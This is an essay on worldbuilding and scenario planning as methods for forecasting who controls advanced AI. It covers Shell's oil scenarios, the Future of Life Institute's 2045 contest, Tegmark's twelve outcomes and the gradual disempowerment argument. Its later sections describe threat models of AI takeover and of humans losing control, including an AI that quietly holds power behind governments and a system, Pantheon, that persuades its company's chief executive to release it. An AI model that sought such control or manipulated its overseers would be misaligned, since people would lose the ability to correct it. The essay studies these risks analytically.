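# Worldbuilding as a forecasting method for who holds control in future AI societies

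## What worldbuilding is and how it differs from prediction

Worldbuilding is the construction of a detailed future society whose institutions, technology and daily life fit together. Novelists and film designers use it to create settings for stories. Since about 2019, researchers and advocacy groups have used it to explore whether governments, companies, small groups, the public or AI systems themselves would hold power once AI systems match or exceed people at most work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, ran a contest for worlds set in 2045. The scenario *AI 2027* moves forward from the present in dated steps. Other groups run tabletop games in which players act out the future.

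Readers often mistake worldbuilding for forecasting in the strict sense. Several methods for thinking about the future have overlapping names, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to apply each one to the same question.

### One question, six methods

Who would control advanced AI in 2045? Control here means being able to make a society's major decisions, including what its AI systems do, and to stop others from reversing them.

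A forecast is a claim about the future with a stated probability. A forecaster would first have to make the question of who holds control precise enough for a judge to settle in 2045. They might then assign a 15 per cent probability (an invented figure) to a single company being able to overrule every national government on the use of the most capable systems. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This forecaster would receive a penalty of 0.0225 if no company has such power and 0.7225 if one does. A single score proves little, but scores over many questions separate good forecasters from bad ones. The probability does not explain how a company would gain that power. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, makes the same criticism of expert surveys, which record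 what experts think but not why.

A scenario describes one possible future, not necessarily the most likely one, and the events that lead to it. Its author might describe how a cyberattack in 2031 led several governments to merge their laboratories into a joint agency, and how by 2045 nobody had the power to dissolve it. Readers can dispute whether each event would lead to the next, but they have no number to score for accuracy.

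Scenario planning prepares an organisation by testing its plans against several scenarios. Farber and Lakhtakia (2008), in *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures*, describe a standard procedure, which they take from Peter Schwartz, a former planner at the oil company Shell. A ministry using it would start from a decision it faces, such as whether to build its own computing centres. Its planners would list the firms, customers and rules close to that decision, add broader forces, and rank everything by importance and by uncertainty. The scenarios would differ on the items that rank high on both, and all of them would include whatever looks certain. The ministry would then check whether its computing centres still made sense in each scenario. This would give it a sturdier plan, but it may still have no view on who will control AI.

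A worldbuilder starts with a society, such as one where elected public assemblies control AI in 2045, and works out how it would run. The builder has to decide who counts the votes, who pays for the electricity, and what happens to a hospital that ignores an assembly's ruling. If the assemblies meet twice a year while AI systems make consequential choices every minute, somebody else is in control between meetings, and the builder has to say who. Much of the method's value lies in exposing inconsistencies like this, which a two-page scenario can overlook.

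A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based game in which players take the roles of governments, companies or others and respond to events. Someone playing a defence minister may seize a laboratory that the game's designer had assumed would stay private. According to Avin, scenario planners explore the future as a team, while wargamers take opposing roles.

Backcasting starts with a desired future and works backward to the steps that would lead there. If the aim is that no single actor can decide what AI systems do in 2045, a treaty might have to be in force by 2040, and inspectors might have to be able to verify compliance some years before that. The exercise can reveal a missing step, but it isn't evidence that anyone will take the remaining steps.

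Real exercises mix these methods. A contest entry can combine a built world with a backcast, and an author who assigns a probability to a scenario has made a forecast, even if the author calls it something else.

### Kahn's reply to his critics

The scenario in this sense comes from Herman Kahn, a physicist who worked from 1947 to 1961 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the American military. Kahn wanted to think through how a nuclear war might start and what would follow, but he had no wars between nuclear powers to study. Farber and Lakhtakia quote his later definition, from a book he wrote with Anthony Wiener, in which scenarios are used to work out step by step how a situation might come about and to find what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along.

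Critics objected that such stories could be dangerously misleading if they were too far from reality. In *The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, the think tank he founded in 1961, Kahn replied that the scenario "is not used as a predictive device". He argued that because the future is partly unknowable, critics cannot be sure that a given story is unrealistic, and that if one is, the fault lies with that story and not with the method. He added that even an unrealistic scenario can help a discussion, if only by letting people see that it is unrealistic.

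That is a fair defence against anyone who grades a scenario as if it were a forecast, but it also makes the method very hard to fault. If scenarios can't be judged by what actually happens, they need some other test. Kahn proposes plausibility, which he calls a great virtue, but he also tells analysts not to be bound by it. He concedes in brackets that scenarios may do little or nothing for the possibilities they leave out. This limitation matters more than a bracketed remark suggests, because the method works by making a few futures vivid.

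### Shell and the oil shock

Scenario planning owes its reputation in business to Shell. From 1965 the company used a system called Unified Planning Machinery to plan six years ahead, on the assumption that existing trends would continue. In 1967 two of its planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, took part in an exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute, and in 1971 Shell began to try its own scenarios.

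In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) admits that the first set of four scenarios, though internally consistent, was of no use to top management. So the planners went back to the actors and asked how much oil each producing country had and how much money it could usefully spend at home. No country had both large reserves and a large capacity to spend. Those with the largest reserves would soon be earning more than they could spend, and would do better to leave oil in the ground. The planners could therefore infer a squeeze on supply from the producers' own interests, without assuming hostility to the West.

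In September 1972 Wack's team presented six scenarios in two families. In the A scenarios, the oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when a price agreement between the oil companies and the producers came up for renegotiation. In the B scenarios, enough oil somehow kept flowing. The embargo came in October 1973, two years earlier than in the A scenarios, and oil prices quadrupled.

Shell (2013) puts the gains from its 1973 scenarios in the billions of dollars, from refineries and installations that it sold or chose not to replace. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, gives a more mixed account. He thought the ability to work with alternative futures was a huge advantage. But in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, Jefferson (2022) also reports that the highest oil price in the January 1973 scenario book was $6.15 a barrel, in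 a scenario titled "Energy Crisis", whereas he had privately guessed $10 to $12 for the years after 1976. The scenarios also cost Shell money. The 1971 set pointed towards coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of a nuclear reactor business, which it gave up in 1981 after concluding that the reactor could not be profitable.

The scenarios also did not persuade most of the company before the embargo of October 1973. By Wack's count, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 set in the months that followed. He thought the 1973 set was much better, but added that the events of that October convinced any managers who still had doubts.

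Historians have been even less enthusiastic. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, reports that fellow historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts whether the scenarios affected Shell's operations at all. Turnbull himself reads Wack's papers as showing that the scenarios did influence the company, though he notes that other oil companies were also warning governments of shortages. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, adds that a study at rival BP had foreseen a constraint on supply, and writes of a "mythologization" of scenarios by Wack's followers.

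The evidence supports the modest conclusion that Shell's planners reasoned well about the producers' motives, got the direction right but the date and price wrong, and gave managers a shared picture that was ready to use when the shock came. The billions can't be credited to scenarios, because nobody knows what Shell would have done without any.

The literature tends to avoid the tension between how scenario planning is described and why it is famous. Harvard Business Review (2013) says that scenario planning in Shell's style "has never really been about predicting the future". Yet the method is famous because it seemed to predict the oil shock, and Wack writes that his team knew the disruption in its 1973 scenarios would happen. If planners credit their hits to foresight and excuse their misses as exploration, no outcome can count against the method. AI scenarios are open to the same problem.

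### Plausible and improbable

Plausibility is the judgement that a world could come about by known causes. It differs from probability because adding detail may well make a world easier to believe while making it less likely. The probability that A and B both happen equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A, so it can never exceed the probability of A alone. Suppose a world for 2045 has twenty features, each with a 90 per cent chance given all those before it. A reader would accept each one, but the probability of all twenty is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 per cent. With forty such features, it is about 1.5 per cent.

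One of Shell's B scenarios shows how this arithmetic can be useful. The planners called it the "three-miracles" scenario, because oil could stay plentiful only if three very unlikely things happened together: enormous discoveries, producers willing to drain their reserves for the benefit of consumers, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. Wack recounts that Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves at 30 per cent in each oil province, and very small in all of them at once. If there were three provinces with independent outcomes, the chance of success in all three would be 0.3 cubed, or 2.7 per cent. Outcomes in real provinces are not independent, since a high oil price pays for drilling everywhere, so the true figure could be higher, though never above 30 per cent. That figure covers only the first of the three miracles. The scenario showed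 managers who had been planning for steady expansion what they had to believe to expect it to continue.

So adding detail to a scenario can make people doubt a comfortable assumption, as well as make a good story seem more likely than it is. Experiments on judgement could test which happens more often.

A built world can be useful even if it has a tiny probability of coming true. "A company controls advanced AI in 2045" could come true in thousands of ways, and might be fairly likely even if each one is almost certain not to happen. A built world is useful as an example of such a class of worlds if its lessons depend on features the class shares rather than on the name of the company or the year of the coup, but authors seldom say which features those are.

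Plausibility can also mislead by ruling out too much. Kahn warned that history is likely to produce sequences of events that most observers would find implausible beforehand, and sometimes even afterwards. An exercise that admits only plausible worlds will therefore exclude some of the futures people most need to hear about.

### From film to futures studies

In *What in the World?*, von Stackelberg and McDowell (2015) brought worldbuilding into futures studies, the academic study of possible futures, as "storyworlds". They worked from two cases, a fictional place called Rilao and the world of the 2002 film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for murders they have yet to commit. The film is a useful example for the question of control because its premise is a change in who may punish whom, and when. In *Worldbuilding in Science Fiction, Foresight and Design*, Zaidi (2019) observes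 that organisations have been using science fiction as a strategic tool, often without knowing that foresight professionals have long made images of the future for the same purpose.

Avin lists several habits of fiction that suit forecasting badly. Writers have to entertain, which favours extremes. They tend to give AI a body, because a robot is easier to film than an algorithm. Some groups' futures are rarely written or rarely read, and nobody holds novelists to account for misleading futures. The preference for bodies does particular harm in forecasts of who holds control. A machine army storming a parliament makes a better scene than a procurement system that officials can no longer switch off, but the procurement system may be the better picture of lost control.

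### Why the question of control invites this method

To estimate the chance of a coup in a given country, forecasters often start by counting how often coups have happened in similar countries. No society has yet lived with machines that match people at most work, so there are no direct cases to count. The nearest substitutes (coups, monopolies, the spread of nuclear weapons) each resemble the case in some respects and differ in others. Kahn recommended using scenarios as artificial case histories when real ones are scarce. He did not add the necessary caution that a scenario's writer chooses its outcome, so a hundred invented seizures of power are evidence about what a hundred writers find believable.

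Control also depends on many actors who watch and respond to one another. Farber and Lakhtakia use the example of a driver who meets a yellow light. Whether the driver speeds up or brakes depends on temper, time of day and location, so an observer can list the possible outcomes more confidently than predict which one will happen. In a contest over AI, laboratories, their governments, rival governments and chip makers all face such choices at the same time. Shell set the best precedent for handling this when it studied the oil producers country by country and asked what each party would want, given its position.

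Institutions themselves may also change. A forecast of whether a legislature will pass a certain law assumes that the legislature will still exist and that its laws will still be binding. That is a safe assumption for next year, but AI systems may be doing much of the work of government by 2045, so a forecast for that year would be assuming part of what it should be trying to find out. A worldbuilder has to say which institutions exist, what powers they have and who obeys them.

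These are reasons to try the method, but they fall well short of showing that it works. People who run such exercises claim that they reveal possibilities participants would otherwise have missed. Kahn's "larger range of possibilities" is the original version of this claim, which can be tested by checking whether the worlds contain anything that was new to anyone. They also claim that the exercises improve judgement, as Wack hoped to do by changing how his managers pictured reality. Participants' testimony can't settle this, because people usually feel wiser after changing their minds, so testing it requires a comparison with people who did not do the exercise.

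The last claim is that the exercises inform policy. Shell's record supports this, but it also shows that a scenario can serve the people who wrote it. The company took its crisis scenario to Edward Heath's British government, and Turnbull finds that it shaped official thinking about energy. He also finds that Shell used it to discourage nationalisation and interference in its operations, and Andersson describes the scenarios as tools of influence. An AI scenario may likewise serve its writer's interests when the writer also builds, sells or campaigns against the technology.

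## Setting the ground rules and building a coherent world

A team builds a world by choosing a question and a date, setting the ground rules, deciding which worlds to build, filling in institutions and daily life, and checking that the parts are consistent. Teams often go back and forth between these steps, but the early ones matter most for who holds control because they determine which answers are allowed.

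Members of the public went through most of these steps in the Future of Life Institute's 2022 *Worldbuilding competition*. It offered more than $100,000 in prizes for plausible, hopeful worlds that included artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The 144 teams came from 44 countries, and 20 of their worlds reached the final.

### The question, the date and the fixed facts

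The contest's question was how AGI could arrive without war, catastrophe or tyranny, and its date was 2045, then 23 years away. How specific a world can be depends on how far ahead it is set. Entrants could still write about the United States and China as they knew them over a span of 23 years. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) looked 1,000 years ahead in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, because they wanted to know what traces of technology astronomers might find around other planets. At that distance, they did not use named states and ideologies, and instead sorted political systems by whether one, few, all or none rule.

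The Future of Life Institute then fixed seven facts about the imagined world. The year is 2045. AGI has existed for at least five years. Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming the world sector by sector. The United States, the European Union and China have maintained a steady but uneasy balance of power. India, Africa and South America are rising fast. The world has avoided major war and other global catastrophes. The world is not a dystopia, and people have good reason to be hopeful.

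The organisers later explained that they wanted entrants to work out how people might avoid power upsets, wars and catastrophes as AGI arrives. One of them added in the comments that they had kept the rest of the world close to today's because they were "varying one thing at a time", and did not claim that such a future was the most likely. This approach is harder to defend here than in a laboratory, where an experimenter can hold the other conditions still. AGI may well change the balance of power, so a rule that holds the balance steady decides part of the answer in advance.

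Ground rules can also conflict with one another. Several commenters doubted that AGI could exist for five years while AI was still changing the world one sector at a time. They expected machines far beyond human ability within a couple of years of AGI, and an unrecognisable world soon afterwards. Another commenter replied with a scenario in which the world economy doubles in eight years (growth of about 9 per cent a year), doubles again in two, and only then grows too fast to follow. If "AGI" means the AI that exists halfway through the first doubling, that leaves four years of the first doubling and two of the second, or six in total. The rules are then consistent, but only with that definition of AGI and that pace of growth. The organiser cited a forecast on the site Metaculus, which at the time put the chance of a takeoff longer than 60 months at about 20 per cent. An exercise can reasonably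 study a future with those odds if it tells readers how unlikely that future is thought to be.

The rule about the balance of power leaves a bigger gap, because it covers how states share power but not whether they are in control. A commenter, kokotajlod, asked whether the organisers would accept a world in which the AGI holds all the real power but people still want the old powers to matter, so the AGI delegates many decisions to Washington, Brussels and Beijing. Such a world would satisfy every rule, yet the AGI could reverse anything the three governments decided.

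### Choosing which worlds to build

The organisers could leave the choice of worlds to the entrants, but a team with time to write only a few needs a way to choose them.

Workshops often use two axes. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes how participants take the two drivers of change they consider most uncertain and combine them into four themes. In a simplified version of Shell's exercise, the drivers are whether the oil producers' cartel holds together and whether the region goes to war. For control of AI, a team might ask whether governments or companies own the most capable systems, and whether there is one such system or many. The four worlds are easy to remember and are bound to differ. However, the scenario writer fills in everything off the axes by habit, and a grid that offers only governments and companies has no place for a world run by public assemblies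 or by the AI systems themselves.

Another way is to start from stock plots. The futures scholar Jim Dator proposed four, which Haqq-Misra and colleagues describe by their direction: growth goes up, collapse goes down, discipline holds steady, and transformation breaks with what came before. In a growth future, today's firms and governments might end up with more of the power they already have, while in a discipline future, a society might protect something it values by limiting what AI may do. The main benefit of having to write all four is that a team can't produce four versions of growth. The categories are loose, though. When Haqq-Misra and colleagues sorted three political futures into them, two needed a double label, "discipline/collapse" and "growth/collapse".

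Morphological analysis is more laborious and more thorough. The team breaks the question into parameters, lists the possible values of each, and strikes out pairs of values that cannot occur together. Every combination that contains no forbidden pair is a candidate world. Here is an invented example with four parameters:

| Parameter | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Who may run the most capable AI systems | governments only; licensed companies; anyone, without permission |
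| Who holds the hardware these systems need | one government; a few companies; people and firms everywhere |
| Who settles major decisions | elected assemblies; appointed officials; AI systems |
| How long a major decision can wait | seconds; days; months |

Four parameters with three values each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 worlds. The parameters form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, so the team has 54 combinations to check.

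"Anyone, without permission" is incompatible with hardware held by one government, since that government could refuse. Ruling out this pair removes the 3 × 3 = 9 worlds that contain it, one for each combination of the other two parameters, and leaves 72. Elected assemblies also cannot settle decisions that have to be made within seconds. Nine worlds contain that pair too, but one was already removed because it contains both clashes, so the team removes eight more and keeps 64.

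Checking 54 pairs isn't much quicker than reading 81 worlds, but the difference grows quickly as parameters are added. Ten parameters with three values each would give 59,049 worlds and only 405 pairs.

Checking options in pairs can miss a clash among three. A state might be able to afford any two of a generous basic income, free computing for every citizen and low taxes, but not all three. The bigger difficulty is that ruling out a pair takes a political judgement. When the team rules out combining government by assembly with decisions made in seconds, it decides, before writing about either, that democracy can't govern fast machines. Someone could object that an assembly can give machines standing instructions in advance, and anyone who accepts this has to put eight worlds back.

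### A real case: Earth in 1,000 years

Haqq-Misra and colleagues split their problem into two tables. The political table has three parameters: whether the economy has scarcity; whether one, few, all or none rule; and whether society is hierarchical or distributed. These give 16 combinations and 20 pairs of values from different parameters. The technology table has five parameters, including how far technology overlaps with the living world and whether anyone plans its development. These give 360 combinations and 113 pairs. Together the tables allow 16 × 360 = 5,760 worlds.

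The researchers scored each pair from 0 for no consistency to 3 for high consistency. Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafted arguments for and against each pair, and the researchers corrected its mistakes and made the final assessment. They kept political pairs that scored at least 2, which removed 8 of the 20, including rule by one in a distributed society, and left three political futures. For technology they required a 3, which removed 50 of the 113 pairs and left 11 futures. They then judged each of the 33 combinations of political and technological futures as a whole, asking whether the guiding myth of the politics (such as "pure democracy") suited that of the technology, and kept 16. Merging those with similar technology left ten worlds.

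Of the ten worlds, one has a single ruler, four have a few rulers, and in five power is widely shared. No world is without a ruler, because every combination with "rule by none" dropped out. Power is widely shared only where scarcity has ended. Haqq-Misra and colleagues assign no likelihoods to the worlds, so these proportions are neither a finding about politics nor odds of one in two for shared power. The proportions follow from the team's scores, and a team that thought people could share power under scarcity would have ended up with a different set of worlds. The political table also counts rulers without distinguishing people from machines. AI systems take charge of their own future in only one of the ten worlds, where they leave Earth and build across the solar system.

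### Filling in the world and checking it

To turn each row of values into a world, Haqq-Misra and colleagues first set five assumptions for all ten worlds, including that humans have neither died out nor split into several species. Claude then drafted a description of 300 to 500 words for each world, and the researchers checked it against the assumptions and the chosen values. They added population figures and a history connecting the world to the present. Next they worked through a list of nine human needs, from subsistence and protection to identity and freedom, and described how people met them or failed to. They decided how people used the land and what machines they had only after describing these needs. This order is useful because it gives every technology a reason to exist.

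They accept that another team could start from the same values and build a different world, and they do not consider this a weakness. It isn't one when the aim is to open up possibilities, but it means we can learn little about a combination of values from a detail in one world built from it. To learn more, we would need several teams to build worlds separately from the same combination, and someone to identify what those worlds had in common.

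The Future of Life Institute let its entrants work in any order but required them to describe the same world in four forms that had to agree with one another. Each form tends to reveal a different kind of mistake.

Entrants wrote a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one figure for every year. Judges marked down incomplete timelines and disqualified those with fewer than ten years. A timeline exposes events in the wrong order, such as a treaty that relies on chip inspections taking effect before anyone has built the inspection equipment. It also exposes implausible rates of change. The organisers gave "GDP rises by 25%" as an example of a figure. An entrant who used it every year for 23 years would end up with an economy about 170 times its original size, and would have to explain how everyday life was still recognisable.

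The 14 prompts, most with a 250-word limit, exposed institutions that didn't fit together. Entrants had to say, in separate answers, how AGI had stayed safe and controlled, whether one system, a few or many were in the lead, and where national decision-making power lay in the United States, the European Union and China. An entrant who wrote in one answer that a single agency oversaw every powerful system, and in another that thousands of comparable systems ran all over the world, would have to explain how the agency found them. Other prompts covered the life expectancy of the richest 1 per cent and the poorest 20 per cent, and which human rights had become better or worse respected since 2022. These made it harder to write a world in which nobody loses out.

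The author writes two stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following one person through a day in 2045, to check whether anyone could live under these institutions. For example, if citizens vote on every important decision an AI system makes, and there are 200 a day that take a minute each, the character spends more than three hours voting. Writing the story will probably make the author notice that this is impractical.

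The last part was an original piece of art, music or video. An artist has to decide on details that a written answer can leave out, such as what a street looks like and whether anyone still goes to work. The artwork is still the weakest of the four checks, because a picture can look good and still be vague. Several commenters complained that it required a skill writers often lack, but another defended it as a way to reach people who don't read fiction.

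### Hopeful rules and convenient assumptions

All these checks test whether a world is internally consistent, but a consistent world can still rest on a false premise. This was the most serious objection to the contest, and it also came from kokotajlod, who did not object to asking for good futures. The commenter argued that whether the future is good depends partly on things nobody can change, such as how quickly AI improves once it reaches human level, or how hard it is to align AI systems (get them to pursue the goals their developers intend). Authors who have to reach a happy ending will "fiddle with the knobs" until these things are favourable. Anyone who then uses the stories to guide policy will be preparing for an easier world than the real one.

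The commenter drew an analogy to COVID. If officials had asked in January 2020 for hopeful stories in which few people die and the economy hardly suffers, writers would have made the virus less infectious, the masks and vaccines more effective, and the public more obedient. A government that planned from those stories might have imposed lockdowns harsh enough to do damage but too mild to stop the virus.

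Even an honest author who sets out to describe a good future can end up assuming favourable conditions too often. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 30 per cent chance that alignment is easy, and that the future turns out well 80 per cent of the time if it is easy and 10 per cent of the time if it is hard. The probability of a good future with easy alignment is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability of a good future with hard alignment is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Easy alignment therefore accounts for 0.24 out of 0.31, or about 77 per cent, of good futures. An author who picked fairly among good futures would usually describe one with easy alignment, even though alignment is probably hard in this example.

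kokotajlod suggested telling entrants to depict a realistic future first and then the actions that steer it somewhere good. The actions could be very difficult, since people can still aim at something difficult. An organiser agreed that the interesting worlds are those that turn out well "due to agency rather than luck", and said the team would consider changing the rules.

One finalist's world relied on better methods of government. After the contest, the finalist admitted in the thread to making the spread of prediction markets and other new institutions look effortless, when in reality it was "a bit of a longshot". The finalist hoped the story would inspire people to do the work, which would partly excuse the lack of realism. That defence is reasonable for institutions, because people can choose to adopt them. It doesn't apply to alignment, which stays just as difficult however inspired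 people are. The finalist thought many other entrants hadn't noticed that alignment was difficult at all.

The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on how people use the worlds. The Future of Life Institute wanted to encourage hopeful thinking, find collaborators and improve its messages, and an easy world does little harm to the search for collaborators. But it also hoped to find policy ideas, and it reported that several of its policy initiatives had come out of a 2019 worldbuilding event. For that purpose the rules were almost backwards, because they fixed things that people's choices help to decide, such as peace and the balance of power, and let entrants decide how hard alignment was. A contest meant to inform policy could instead make alignment harder than people would like and ask entrants to work out whether peace would last.

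### Too few stories

A team can write only a few worlds, no matter how it chooses them. Workshops usually produce three to five narratives, according to a review of the field cited by Abdelwahed and colleagues. A team that wrote four of the 64 worlds left in the example above would cover about 6 per cent of them.

Their program, Polyscene, generates the stories. An analyst first lists the actions that can occur, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. The analyst also states what every actor wants, what the organisation cares about, and which drivers distinguish one ending from another. The program then searches all the sequences of events up to a set length. It keeps a sequence only if every action serves the actor's aims, responds to another actor's move, or leads to an action that does either. The events must also be connected, and the facts must not contradict each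 other. In the simplified oil example, the program rejects a story in which an embargo continues after the cartel has split, because a divided cartel couldn't enforce one. Finally, the program drops endings that the organisation already expects or has no reason to care about, and keeps one story for each remaining ending.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tried this on six countries: China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. These form 15 pairs, each of which can be at war or at peace, so there are 2^15 = 32,768 possible endings. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events per story, the program found eight endings, in which five of the pairs went to war. By January 2026, three of those five pairs had fought (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten had.

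Someone picking five pairs at random would include all three wars only about 2 per cent of the time, but nobody who followed the news would pick at random. The starting data already described Iran as hostile to Israel and the United States, and Russia as tense with Ukraine. The researchers also published the test after the wars, so they knew about them when they designed the model, even though its data stopped in 2020. The result shows that the program can find sensible stories, but gives little reason to think that anyone using it in 2021 would have foreseen the wars.

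The misses are more informative. When Abdelwahed and colleagues applied the program to shipping routes, it found that container lines might divert from the Suez Canal, as they did from December 2023, but not that European factories would stop for lack of parts, as several did in January 2024. In the model, a factory stopped only after six events (a disruption, three late deliveries and two draws on its stock), and a story could hold only five. The program also could not produce the shipping company Maersk's response to the Panama Canal drought, which was to carry containers across Panama by rail, because nobody had put a railway in the model.

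Kahn conceded that scenarios may do little to help with possibilities they leave out, and the same is true when a program writes them. The researchers could take their 65 types of action for wars from an existing catalogue of international events, but they had to piece together the 17 for shipping from five sources. An analyst studying control of AI would probably have to start from nothing, writing down how a company might come to overrule a government and what would have to be true first, before the program could produce a story where that happens.

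## Specifying who holds control

The contest's rules allowed a world in which the US, the EU and China make all the official decisions but an AGI could reverse any of them. An entrant could truthfully say that either the governments or the AGI controls that world. To give a single answer about who holds control, the entrant has to be more specific about what each party can do.

### Five questions to ask of a world

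1. Who has legal authority? Some body makes the binding decisions, including decisions about AI.
2. Who owns the computing power and the models? Anyone with enough chips and a copy of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can run it.
3. Whose instructions do the AI systems follow? They may obey their owner, their user, a government or nobody.
4. Who can replace or stop them? Somebody may have a switch and still be unable to live with the consequences of using it.
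5. Do the state and the economy still depend on human labour and consent? If they do, people can bring them to a halt by refusing to work, pay or obey.

This list is a reading aid, not a theory of power. It combines prompts that the exercises use separately, such as the contest's questions about AI safety and national decision-making. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, asked whether the public could download powerful models and whether developers knew how to make AI systems share their goals. It also considered job losses, which bear on the fifth question.

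The answers can all point to different parties, and a party with a good answer to only one question may not have much control.

### A government that cannot replace its AI

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains five scenarios, each with two endings. In the "Big AI" scenario, five American firms lead by early 2027, and their AI agents do useful work under human supervision.

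In the ending called "Silicon blackmail", Washington bars cloud companies from hosting the training of large open models and claims that the ban applies abroad. The European Commission responds with surprise audits and steeper penalties. Two of the Big Five American firms suspend their European operations. By 2028 office workers depend on the Big Five's tools because they have no real alternative, and the three firms still in Europe hint they might leave too. The Commission refuses to give in. Within weeks American firms start pausing their services, and Europeans scramble to keep essential digital infrastructure running.

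The Commission has legal authority throughout, and the firms own the models. European users give the systems their daily instructions, but only while the firms provide the service. Either the Commission or the firms can stop the systems in Europe, but no one in Europe can keep them running or bring in a good substitute. An elected government in this position can therefore enforce a refusal but can't get what it wants. The economy still needs human workers, many of whom now depend on the firms' tools.

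The other ending, "The agent economy", starts from the same point, but a European company, NimbusAI, has trained a competitive model on European computers. One American firm carries out its threat to leave and the other four stay. The Commission has no more legal authority than before, but the threat is weaker because customers can go elsewhere.

This comparison suggests a clear hypothesis, that a government's legal power over AI firms is of little use unless the government has another supplier. The comparison is not clean, because American policy also differs between the two endings and the writers chose both results. The "Arms race" scenario illustrates how a state could use the same threat as a firm. After the president of the Commission hints publicly at a secret American AI project, the United States threatens to withdraw its AI products from Europe, and European leaders soften their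 statements.

### Tegmark's twelve outcomes

In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, described twelve possible outcomes of the pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In a table, he noted for each outcome whether humans exist, whether they are safe and happy, and whether they are in control.

| Outcome | What happens | Humans in control? |
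|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | People and machines coexist under property rights | No |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society by strict rules, and most people approve | No |
| Egalitarian utopia | People abolish property and share a guaranteed income | Yes, with a question mark |
| Gatekeeper | An AI interferes only to prevent another superintelligence | Partly |
| Protector god | A hidden AI looks after people and lets them feel in charge | Partly |
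| Enslaved god | People confine an AI and use what it produces | Yes |
| Conquerors | AI gets rid of people | No humans remain |
| Descendants | AI replaces people, who see it as a worthy heir | No humans remain |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some people alive, and they hate it | No |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans the research | Yes |
| Reversion | People return to life without advanced technology | Yes |
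| Self-destruction | People wipe themselves out before building superintelligence | No humans remain |

Tegmark marks humans as in control in four of the outcomes, but in three of them (the egalitarian utopia, 1984 and reversion) nobody has built a superintelligence. Humans control a superintelligence only in the enslaved god outcome. Because Tegmark defined the outcomes himself, this shows how few ways of keeping control he could describe, but it isn't evidence that control is rare.

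The column also treats humans as one group. It gives the same "yes" to a surveillance state as to a village without electricity, and it doesn't show whether the keepers of an enslaved god are an elected council or one man. "Partly" is just as imprecise, because it covers both a gatekeeper and a protector god. Under a gatekeeper, people can decide everything except whether to build a rival AI. A protector god could overrule them on anything, though it chooses to intervene discreetly, so they have no real control.

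### Losing control without a seizure of power

Tegmark's table describes each outcome at a single point in time, so it can't show a loss of control that takes decades. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently even if AI improved only step by step and no AI system ever plotted to take over.

They start from two ways people keep institutions working in their interest. One is deliberate: people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. The other is that institutions depend on people, which is easy to miss because it has always been true. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, so both do badly if they neglect people for too long. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour.

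AI could weaken people's control over both the economy and the state. A firm that hands its decisions to AI gains an advantage over one that insists on close human oversight, so competition pushes every firm to do the same. People who expect machines to take certain jobs stop training for them, which makes the machines harder to do without. As the share of income going to labour falls, households have less say in what the economy produces. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Citizens might use the state to protect their economic position, but firms that profit from replacing them can spend those profits on influencing policy and public opinion.

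Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In an invented example, people direct 95 of every 100 units of spending today and AI systems direct the other 5. Human-directed spending grows by 3 per cent a year and AI-directed spending by 20 per cent. After 20 years, people spend about 172 units, 80 per cent more than at the start, but AI systems spend about 192. The human share has fallen to 47 per cent, and after 30 years it is 16 per cent. Nobody gets poorer during this time, which is one reason people might not resist.

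During all this, the answers to the first three of the five questions could stay the same. The same parliament passes the laws, people own the companies, and every AI system does what its owner asks. The answer to the fifth question changes first, and then the answer to the fourth, because a society that can no longer function without its AI systems has no practical way to stop them. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each system with its designers' intentions isn't enough, because even a perfectly obedient system will help its owner compete, and competition pushes people out.

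The argument has weak points. People who own the AI companies would still have income and could give orders. Kulveit and colleagues accept that human owners might share in the growth, but expect AI systems to work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise closely. Much of the argument depends on that expectation, and supervision might improve along with the AI. Also, states that get their revenue from something other than their citizens' work don't always ignore those citizens. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil and still needs Norwegians to staff its police and ministries.

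*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another assumption common to several accounts of this kind, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose their influence. This assumption could well be wrong, because frontier AI needs chip factories, power stations and paying customers, and a society in which most households are losing their income may not supply them. The process could then stall or end in a collapse that leaves nobody in control.

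"Take-off", the fastest of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, shows what the middle of such a process might look like. In 2028 the American president asks a leading company, FrontierAI, to release its internal AI system, Pantheon, to the public. The chief executive resists until Pantheon persuades him. By 2030 people still hold the top jobs in most organisations, but their work is to approve what AI systems recommend, because the systems are nearly always right.

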